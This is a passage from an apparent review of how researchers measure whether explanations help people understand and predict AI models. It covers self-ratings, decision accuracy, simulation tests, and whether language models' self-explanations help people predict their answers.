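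Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the overconfidence arose. They understood the shading for a single borrower but struggled to tell how far it applied to other borrowers. Some concluded from a few striking cases, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another factor, such as gender, had also contributed. When a later case broke a pattern they had assumed, some called the AI illogical.

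### When people learn more and rate themselves no higher

Ratings can also miss an improvement. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency commissioned to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work but never put into live use. The 43 participants had no technical knowledge of AI, and 31 of them worked in small groups while 12 worked alone. They read a short newspaper-style article about the system and rated their understanding from 1 to 5. They then explored up to 36 printed questions and answers about it, solved four tasks about an invented job-seeker and rated their understanding again.

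The ratings barely changed overall. Twenty people gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. Yet many said in interviews that they now understood the system better. One participant, who rated their understanding as good both times, said the second "good understanding" was "much more informed" than the first. Schmude and colleagues call this calibrating understanding. People judge how much they know against how much they think there is to know, and the explanations had increased both.

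The same thing could happen to A. Before applying, A may think that lenders just look at income and may rate this understanding 4 out of 5. If the lender then sends a booklet covering debts, missed payments and how the model learned from past loans, A learns a great deal but also sees how much more there is to know, and might lower the rating to 3.

The task scores add to the doubt about ratings. The 12 people whose ratings rose got an average of 2.6 of the four tasks right, and the 11 whose ratings fell got 2.5. One job-seeker's rating rose from 1 to 4 and a training counsellor's fell from 5 to 2, but both got two tasks right. People who worked alone averaged 3.2 correct answers and those in groups 2.2, but the average rating changed by no more than 0.2 points in either setting.

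These scores can't show how much anyone learned, because participants did the tasks only once, after receiving the explanations. Three of the four tasks only required people to find information on the sheets, and each task had two or three possible answers, so someone guessing would get about 1.7 of the four right on average. The evidence that people learned something while their ratings stayed the same therefore comes mostly from their own reports.

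In a 2019 experiment by Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors, showing people the inner workings of an algorithm improved their scores on a test of understanding but did not significantly raise their ratings of their own understanding. Accounts of the ratings differ. Schmude and colleagues, who cite the experiment as support, say the ratings fell, while Rong and colleagues say there was no significant effect.

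This also makes the loan experiment harder to interpret. In its last stage, Chromik and colleagues showed participants the right answers together with the attributions for each case, and one participant said that another round would bring a much better understanding. Some people may therefore have known the most about the model when they gave their lowest ratings, at the end. A rating can fall because someone has discovered an old mistake, learned something new, or both. Schmude and colleagues suggest also asking people how much information they feel they have about the system, to see whether their standard has changed.

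### Better decisions without understanding

Decisions can be scored as right or wrong, so measuring them avoids the main weakness of ratings. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 80 papers on people making decisions with an AI's help. The tasks include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, diagnosing disease, approving loans and choosing food for imaginary aliens. In a typical study, people see the AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and then decide for themselves.

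Suppose that the lender gives its loan officers the final say. The model recommends approval or refusal, and its recommendation is right for 80 of every 100 applications. An officer can make a correct decision by accepting a right recommendation or by overruling a wrong one. The officer's accuracy is therefore

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × s

where a is the share of recommendations that are right, r is the share of those right recommendations that the officer accepts, and s is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrules. Three officers can reach the same accuracy in very different ways.

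| Officer's method | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations overruled (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Ignores the model and relies on experience | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Uses the explanations to check each recommendation | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Only the third officer needs to understand the explanations. The first relies on the model completely, perhaps out of trust or to finish early, and the second would do as well without the model. Reporting r and s separately shows that the first officer catches no mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish the other two, because an experienced officer can spot a bad recommendation without knowing how the model produced it.

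A researcher can account for prior skill by having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation and then letting them revise their decision. Lai and colleagues list seven studies in which people made their own prediction first. An explanation's effect can also depend on the person's skill. Rong and colleagues report a study by Paleja and co-authors in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'.

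A comparison between people with and without explanations is also necessary, since the recommendation alone may improve decisions. In one of the studies that Rong and colleagues review, explanations had no significant effect on performance, while showing people the model's predictions improved it. Even when the group with explanations does better, its members may only have become more willing to accept recommendations. Without explanations, a loan officer might accept 64 of the 80 right recommendations and overrule 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for 76 correct decisions. If authoritative-looking explanations persuade the officer to accept 76 of the right recommendations and overrule only 4 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, although the officer catches a third as many mistakes as before. Accuracy would fall if the lender used the same explanations with a model that was right only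 half the time.

Understanding can also fail to improve decisions. The lender's programmer can predict every recommendation but doesn't know who tends to repay, so can't tell which ones to overrule. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which people shown a transparent model did better on a test of understanding but were worse at identifying the model's incorrect predictions. A researcher who measured only one of these would have judged the transparent model helpful or harmful depending on which one they chose.

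### What happens when researchers compare the measures

Zana Buçinca and co-authors compared the measures directly in a 2020 paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Their experiments used example-based and rule-based explanations in tasks about the nutritional content of meals in photographs. In the proxy task, people used an explanation to predict the AI's decision. In the actual decision task, they judged the meals themselves with the AI's help.

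Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task. People's ratings of trust and preference during the decision task also did not predict how well they performed on it. Rong and colleagues conclude that people may prefer one explanation in a simulated task and another in real use, and that even slight differences between a proxy task and the intended application can make the proxy task's findings invalid for that application.

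This complicates replacing ratings with tests, because predicting the AI's output is one of the main tests of understanding. If an explanation is meant to improve decisions, the experiments are a good reason to measure decisions directly, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend for the strongest evidence, but not to treat decisions as a measure of understanding. A person who predicts the AI well has shown some understanding of it, but a person who judges a meal well may have used knowledge of food, so the two scores can differ even if both tasks work as intended.

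The result may also not apply widely because, as Lai and colleagues note, the researchers in these experiments simulated the AI and its explanations by hand. Simulation gives researchers more control over what participants see, but the explanations can differ from those a working method would produce.

The right measure depends on who receives the explanation. A lender that wants fewer wrongful refusals should count how many its officers make. The applicant, A, makes no such decisions. The closest equivalent is whether A's next application succeeds, but that depends on A's salary as much as on A's understanding.

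### What ratings are good for

Only the person can say whether an explanation was tiring to read or whether they would want another like it. Their comments can also reveal why an explanation failed. A job-seeker in the Austrian study, who got one of the four tasks right, compared the texts to letters from a court, in which every word is clear but the context is not. A designer can see from the score that something went wrong, and learn from the comment to start with the language.

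Ratings are also more informative alongside a test score. Among people who fail a prediction test, those who feel sure of their answers are more likely to act on them, as A does when promising the sister a loan. Someone who passes but feels unsure may never use what they know. Chromik and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every prediction and found that crowd workers were more confident on average than moderated participants, despite getting slightly fewer answers right. Rong and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of measure in every study and advise against relying on a single question such as "Do you trust the model explanation?"

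Finally, a rating can help the person who gives it. In the loan experiment, 85% of the moderated participants and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. A lender could ask customers to rate how well they understand a decision, predict what the model would do with two or three other applications, and then see the answers. Customers would then find out about any mistakes in their predictions before they apply again.

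## Can the person predict what the AI will do on a new case?

A lender runs a simulation test when it asks customers to predict its model's decisions on other applications and then marks their answers. The test is named for what the customers do, which is simulate the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two forms of the test in 2017, and researchers still use both. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines them in nearly the same terms.

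### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the person predicts the AI's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and usually an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. The lender could ask A one question of each kind.

- Forward: an applicant earns 3,100 euros a month, pays 1,900 on debts and has missed no payment in the last year. Will the model approve or refuse? (It will approve, because the applicant has 1,200 euros left.)
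- Counterfactual: the model refused A, who earns 2,400 euros, pays 1,600 on debts and has missed no payment. What would it have decided if A had paid 1,350 on debts and nothing else had changed? (It would have approved, because A would have had 1,050 euros left.)

A can answer both questions from the letter. If the tester added a missed payment to the first question, A would probably get it wrong, as with the sister's application.

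Doshi-Velez and Kim had a harder counterfactual task in mind, in which people edit the input themselves to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the edits and asked only for predictions, because this is easier on a large scale. The choice affects what the test measures, because in Speith and co-authors' terms, editing an application to get it approved is intervening, while judging the effect of a ready-made edit is predicting.

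Hase and Bansal ran their forward test in four steps.

1. The person studies 16 inputs with the model's outputs but without explanations.
2. The person predicts the outputs for new inputs, without seeing the model's answers or looking back at the examples.
3. The person returns to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The person predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The difference between the two rounds of predictions is the gain:

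gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Accuracy here means the share of predictions that match the model's output, even where that output is wrong. If a person predicts 11 of 20 decisions correctly without explanations and 14 of 20 with them, accuracy rises from 55% to 70%, a gain of 15 percentage points. A drop in accuracy suggests the explanations misled people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same measure to language models' explanations of their own answers.

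The subtraction is necessary because people can learn a lot from examples alone. If A had seen 16 decisions and no letter, A might still have noticed that the model refuses people with large debts. A researcher who looked only at the final score would attribute that knowledge to the explanation too.

### Knowing the right answer instead of the model

People can also score well because they know the subject. Suppose the lender's model predicts who will repay and is right in 90% of cases. A banker who has never seen the model but judges borrowers perfectly could take the forward test, answer with what each applicant will actually do, and match the model in 90% of cases.

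The usual remedy is to choose test cases so that the model is wrong in half of them. The banker then scores 50%, the same as a coin toss when there are only two possible answers.

| Person taking the test | Score if the model is right in 90% of test cases | Score if it is right in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Judges borrowers perfectly and ignores the model | 90% | 50% |
| Judges 80% of borrowers correctly and ignores the model | 74% | 50% |
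| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Predicts the model perfectly | 100% | 100% |

The 74% figure holds only if this person's mistakes are independent of the model's. The person matches the model when both are right (0.8 × 0.9) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1). With more than two possible answers, an equal split between cases the model gets right and wrong is not enough to bring the banker down to the level of guessing. With five possible outputs, guessing would score 20% but the banker would still score 50%, so the model would have to be wrong in 80% of the test cases.

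Knowledge of the subject distorts the gain from explanations less than the raw score. The banker scores 90% with or without explanations, so the gain is correctly zero. But a high starting score leaves little room for improvement, so a researcher who tests many such people could wrongly conclude that a good explanation is useless.

Hase and Bansal balanced their cases in this way and also made each output equally common, so that nobody could do well by always giving the same answer. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the output and half did not. They told participants about the balancing and checked that they understood it. But the balanced test cases no longer resemble the ones the model usually handles. Someone who understands the model's normal behaviour but not its rare errors will score lower on the test than they would in practice.

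Researchers can also prevent participants from relying on what they already know about the subject by hiding what the categories mean or inventing the data. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used invented data and found that some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong rule.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

In the forward test as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, people see the explanation for the same case they have to predict. Suppose A has to predict the decision on a neighbour's application and can read the lender's letter to the neighbour. The letter says the neighbour has 700 euros left and the lender requires 1,000. A can answer "refuse" without looking at the application. A could do this even if the word "refused" were deleted from the letter, because the reason implies the decision.

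Many standard explanations have the same problem of revealing information about the model's output. LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, comes with an estimate of that output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) imagine the extreme case of a heatmap that encodes only the model's output. People who saw it during the test could predict every output without learning anything about how the model works.

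Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explaining and for testing. Their own forward and counterfactual tests avoided this problem. In the forward test, people saw explanations only while studying the examples, and then predicted new cases without explanations. In the counterfactual test, the explanation for the original input stayed on the screen while people predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

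If people can't see the explanations during the test, it partly measures memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples. Colin and colleagues gave people only five examples at a time and let them look back at these during the test.

### How much explanations help

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

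- LIME approximates the model around one input with a simple weighted sum and shows the weights.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably give the same output.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output.
- Prototype shows a similar case that the model has learned, along with the features that make it similar.
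- Composite combines the other four.

Without explanations, people correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for the reviews and 70.7% for the income data. The table shows the gains with explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns group the answers by data, and the last two group the same answers by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
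|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 gains were statistically significant, LIME's on the income data and Prototype's in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, although these comparisons aren't independent because every answer counts in two columns. The study was also too small to show that the other explanations don't work. Even for LIME on the income data, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. Larger studies with people are slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers have begun to use language models in place of participants, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*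 (2026).

Two of the review questions suggest why the same explanation can help with one case and not another. The network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered sentence replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the two words that LIME had marked as positive. The network still rated it positive, and five of six people who saw LIME or Prototype explanations predicted this, compared with three of six before they saw them.

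The other sentence called a film "bittersweet", and the network again rated it as positive. Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the condition no longer applied and Anchor gave no information about what the output would be. The output became negative. Only seven of the 13 people who answered after seeing one of the five explanations predicted the change correctly.

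People also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. They rated LIME and Composite highest, but the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

Hase and Bansal credited the explanations with any improvement between the two rounds. Colin and colleagues objected that everyone had seen the explanations second, so practice could have contributed. In their own study, each of the 1,150 participants saw only one kind of explanation or none. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without explanations, and did this three times.

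Colin and colleagues used three tasks. Six groups saw heatmaps from different attribution methods while studying the examples, and a seventh saw no heatmap. An eighth saw a heatmap that marked eye-catching parts of the image and was unrelated to the model. This was a control in case any heatmap would make people look more carefully.

- One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, instead of by the animal.
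- Another told apart the leaves of two plant families, which is hard for people who aren't botanists.
- A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

For the animals, the model was wrong about half of the images. Colin and colleagues did not balance the leaves this way, because they didn't expect lay people to know the answers. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for five of the eight groups.

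| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves, a much larger effect than any in the earlier study. Three of the six methods helped significantly on this task and three on the leaves, but only SmoothGrad did so on both. None helped with the foxes. The method has to suit the task. Colin and colleagues suspect that Saliency's scattered dots work for fine details, such as the veins of a leaf, but make it hard to see that a model is relying on a whole background.

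They think heatmaps failed for the foxes because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Someone who learns that the model looked at a fox's ears still doesn't know whether pointed ears or broad ones count towards "kit fox". For a wolf in the snow, knowing where the model looked is enough. Their finding that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas looked alike in both categories supports this. The account is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

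Colin and colleagues found no sign that the fox heatmaps were less faithful to the model, which would be the obvious alternative explanation. On the other two tasks, some of the methods that scored best on a standard measure of faithfulness were among the least useful to people.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A lender might publish its rule instead of explaining single decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the effect of this kind of openness in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight. With two facts, the formula was

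price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The rounded predictions were the same in every version for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw 12 new ones. Those who had a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The researchers measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction. Knowing the housing market would not have helped much, because on the ten ordinary apartments among the 12, someone who guessed the true price every time would have missed the model's prediction by about 180,000 dollars on average.

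People who saw the two-fact formula came closest to the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. The formulas stayed on the screen, so anyone could have calculated the answer, but eight multiplications are probably more than most people will do in their heads.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-fact formula adds 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, so it put the price at about 1.5 million dollars. People who had no model thought the apartment was worth much less. Everyone who saw the model's price gave a higher estimate than that group, but people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who couldn't.

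Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that people who saw no formula seemed to assume the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Having just written down a low number may have helped them resist the model's price, whereas people who had predicted the model well had just written down a number that was far too high.

Later experiments tested this account. The second, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard of the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's predictions, yet people who saw the formula again corrected less. This suggests that writing down those guesses wasn't the whole cause of the earlier result. When a message pointed out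 the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared, so the formula had apparently drawn people's attention away from the apartment.

The experiments also suggest that asking people to predict the model's output, as a simulation test does, may make them more likely to accept that output.

### With the explanation in view or from memory

In the apartment experiments, the formula stayed in view during the test, while Colin and colleagues took the heatmaps away. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested the same people with and without the explanation in view and found that which explanation does better can depend on whether people can still see it. Their 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. One group learned from a decision tree, another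 from the weights of a formula, and a third from both. In the preparatory study, the categories were called only "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

The tree was much more useful while people could see it. With the tree in view, they correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs. Without it, both figures fell to 63.9%. People who had learned from weights did about as well whether or not the weights were in view. When people could see the explanation, they predicted the mushroom outputs better with the tree than with the weights (78.7% against 65.6%), but when they had to rely on memory, they predicted the wine outputs better if they had learned from the weights (72.3% against 63.9%).

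These differences are not gains as the formula above defines them, because everyone had studied an explanation and their score without it included whatever they remembered. A lender can still use the result. If customers will keep the letter and consult it before they apply again, a fair test lets them see it while they answer.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used a counterfactual task, in which people had to change the output by changing one attribute as little as possible. For the wines, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. The researchers conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones, which fits the extra reasoning they require. But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because a guess in the forward test is right half the time, while a random edit isn't guaranteed to succeed that often.

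Some people may also have failed this test because they followed the explanation correctly. The trees and weights only approximated the network. Suppose a tree shows that a wine changes category at 11% alcohol, but the network changes its output only at 11.4%. A person who moves the value to 11.1% has read the tree correctly, but the answer counts as wrong because the network's output stays the same. This is more likely when people are told to make the smallest possible change, as they were here.

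### Asking questions instead of reading a report

In all of these studies, the researchers decided what people would see, whereas a customer who phones the lender can ask about whatever is still unclear. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, tested whether being able to ask questions leads to better predictions. They recruited 200 people online and analysed results from 107. The task was again to judge whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year.

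Participants first judged ten people without any information about the model, to measure their intuition. They then studied ten cases. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's output and its explanations, and predicted the output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted what the model would do with the first ten people. For 54 participants, all the explanations came at once in a report. The other 53 chose questions from a list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and received the answers in a chat window.

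The two groups started with similar intuition, but the chat group did better on the final test (p = 0.004). The reported statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the chat group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen member of the report group. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the model or in their predictions during the learning phase.

Mindlin and colleagues marked the first test against people's real incomes and the last one against the model's outputs, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure improvement. They also did not balance the cases by whether the model was right, so participants who were good at judging income could score well without understanding the model. Neither problem explains the difference between the groups, because participants were randomly assigned to get the chat or not. The exclusions are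 more worrying. Nearly half of the participants were excluded from the analysis, some because they had justified their final answers with an attribute invented as an attention check. If one format led more people to make that mistake, the exclusions could have made the groups less comparable.

It is also unclear why the chat worked. People may remember an answer better when they have asked for it, or the full report may have been too long. Participants who asked more about single attributes tended to score higher, but this may be because keen participants both ask more and learn more. The highest scorers asked especially often what would happen if one attribute changed, which is close to what the test required. Yet both they and the lowest scorers rated the answers to those questions as the least useful.

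Two later studies of conversations about explanations measured something other than prediction. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested whether people could judge models by having them pick the most accurate of three. *SimXAI* (2026) compared two versions of a chat system over 30 sessions. People correctly answered more questions about the explanations when they used the version that kept better track of the conversation. Both versions were chats, so the result doesn't show whether asking questions is better than reading a report.

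## Do language models' accounts of themselves help people predict them?

A model that prices apartments or sorts leaves does one job, so people can study a few examples and then predict new cases. A language model answers questions about anything, and seeing 16 of its answers about sandwiches, birds and prime ministers would give a person little idea of the next one. Most users don't study examples anyway, and have only their one question, the model's answer and perhaps its self-explanation.

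A tester can't ask people to predict the model's answer to the question it explained, because self-explanations often state that answer, for example by ending with "so the answer is no". Instead, the tester asks them to predict the model's answer to a related question. This is counterfactual simulation, with a reworded question in place of an altered loan application.

### What an explanation implies

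Chen, Zhong and colleagues developed this test for free-form explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because bacon is pork and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect the model to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it misled readers about how the model would answer.

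The test has four steps.

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation.
3. Three people decide whether the original answer and explanation imply an answer to each follow-up. If they imply none, the researchers drop the question.
4. The model answers the remaining follow-ups, and the researchers compare its answers with the implied ones.

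They then calculate two scores:

precision = follow-ups where the model gives the implied answer ÷ follow-ups with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-ups with an implied answer

Suppose three follow-ups remain for the BLT explanation: "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" and "Do most people in Rabat eat ham?" If the model gives the answer the explanation implies to two of them, precision is 67%. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words across the two, ignoring words such as "is" and "most". The Casablanca questions share three of six words, a similarity of 0.5, and neither shares any with the Rabat question. The average similarity over the three pairs is 0.17, so generality is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. An explanation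 with high generality gives people expectations about many different questions, but those expectations can all be wrong.

Chen and colleagues asked people what an explanation implies because people disagreed about what they could predict from it. When told that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because of their average lifespans, some people thought they could predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks, and others didn't. Chen and colleagues settled on a rule that people should follow the explanation where it applies and fill gaps with their own common sense. This rule can penalise a consistent model. If an explanation implies that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect the model to say that pigs can, but a model that wrongly classes pigs as herbivores may say they can't.

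On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering (chain of thought) and 84% when it justified its answer afterwards (post-hoc). GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% either way. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.02), so training models to write explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

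These percentages measure how well the explanations match the model's behavior more than how well readers understood them. A reader who expects a yes for pork belly has understood the explanation, even though the prediction is wrong. The percentages also don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without one.

### What people predicted with and without the explanation

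In January 2026, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth compared people's predictions with and without a model's explanation in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. The students worked with 50 StrategyQA questions, each with seven altered versions. In the first phase, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. For each prediction, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, chose yes or no, and wrote a sentence or so about why.

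In one item, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley. The altered question was whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of real pins. GPT-4's explanation cited shape and weight, but also that Oscars are awards and would get damaged, so it supports predicting either yes or no.

Language models produced three of the seven versions, under instructions to write a follow-up whose answer they could confidently guess. Hong and Roth designed the other four around the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, such as being truthful and relevant. The table gives the students' accuracy on 100 questions of each kind. It also shows how often the answer to the altered question differed from the original answer, measured on the larger question set.

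| Altered question | Answer changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption (the modified Oscars) | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Adds relevant facts | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Swaps a key word for a related one | 40% | 76% | 80% |
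| Changes a word of degree ("all" to "some") | 40% | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a somewhat larger benefit. Everyone also saw the explanations second, so practice may have contributed. The rise in confidence is much harder to dismiss, which is worrying for anyone who judges explanations by how sure people feel.

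The students' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One student read that US schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict an answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. But the explanations often didn't cover the condition that had changed, and sometimes they persuaded people to abandon a correct prediction. One student saw mail carriers compared with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred how the model would judge police officers.

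Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make their results comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was already old when this study appeared. The students' results may not hold for newer models, which write different explanations and may follow them more or less consistently than the older models do.

### How the altered question changes the verdict

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language model judges, with more questions and with explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 for the stronger judge, GPT-4.1. These gains aren't directly comparable to the students' two points, because judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while students always had to choose. The figures below are for GPT-4's chains of thought and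 follow-ups written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Questions attempted | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, without explanation | 56.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Weaker, with explanation | 91.4% | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| Stronger, without explanation | 76.8% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Stronger, with explanation | 91.9% | 80.9% | 88.1% |

The explanations mostly led the judges to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. If the judges had tossed a coin whenever they declined, the weaker one would have gained about 16 points instead of 33, and the stronger one about 7 instead of 15. These gains would still be larger than the students' on this kind of question. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* argues that judges can bypass the explanation, so it is also unclear whether they can stand in for people.

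The type of altered question mattered as much as the judge. With GPT-4's chains of thought, the stronger judge gained 23 points on questions that changed a word of degree but only one point on questions that added facts, where it was already right 82% of the time. A researcher who used only one of these sets would find the same explanations either very helpful or nearly useless, depending on the set. The students gained most on the questions with added facts.

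Part of the difference comes from the strategy of predicting that the model will repeat its first answer. In the larger question set, this strategy would be right about 65% of the time for questions with added facts, but only about half the time for questions written by language models. Several students said they had assumed the model would be consistent, and they were most accurate on the kinds of question where answers changed least.

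Judges also tended to repeat the first answer, even when it was wrong. Explanations generally reduced this tendency. For GPT-4's wrong answers, repetition fell by 20 to 30 points on the follow-ups written by language models, but mostly by less than 10 points on the other four kinds. Because the task is to predict the model, abandoning a wrong answer improves a judge's score only if the model abandons it too. Hong and Roth are therefore only partly right to see this as explanations correcting a bias.

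Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise the follow-up questions in earlier tests for changing one thing at a time, for describing incoherent cases, and for straying so far from the original question that people have to guess what information the model has. Suppose a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person needs to know what weight it would give the bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

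Mayne and colleagues instead took follow-up questions from real records. For example, a question and its follow-up might describe two heart patients who differ in at most two attributes. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, kept only follow-ups where the model and the judge disagreed about the correct answer, so a judge that gives its own answer fails to predict the model's. This has the same purpose as balancing the test cases and the same drawback, which is that the questions no longer resemble ordinary ones.

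### Reasons in words or the parts that mattered

A feature attribution can also be put into words, for example by naming the sentence in a text that most influenced the answer. In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared such attributions with self-explanations in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge, GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers the judge predicted exactly.

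| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and words together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Isolated words did not help the judge, probably because they lack context. Making an attribution more fluent removed most of its value. Chains of thought helped far more than post-hoc explanations, although the January study had found no clear difference between the two.

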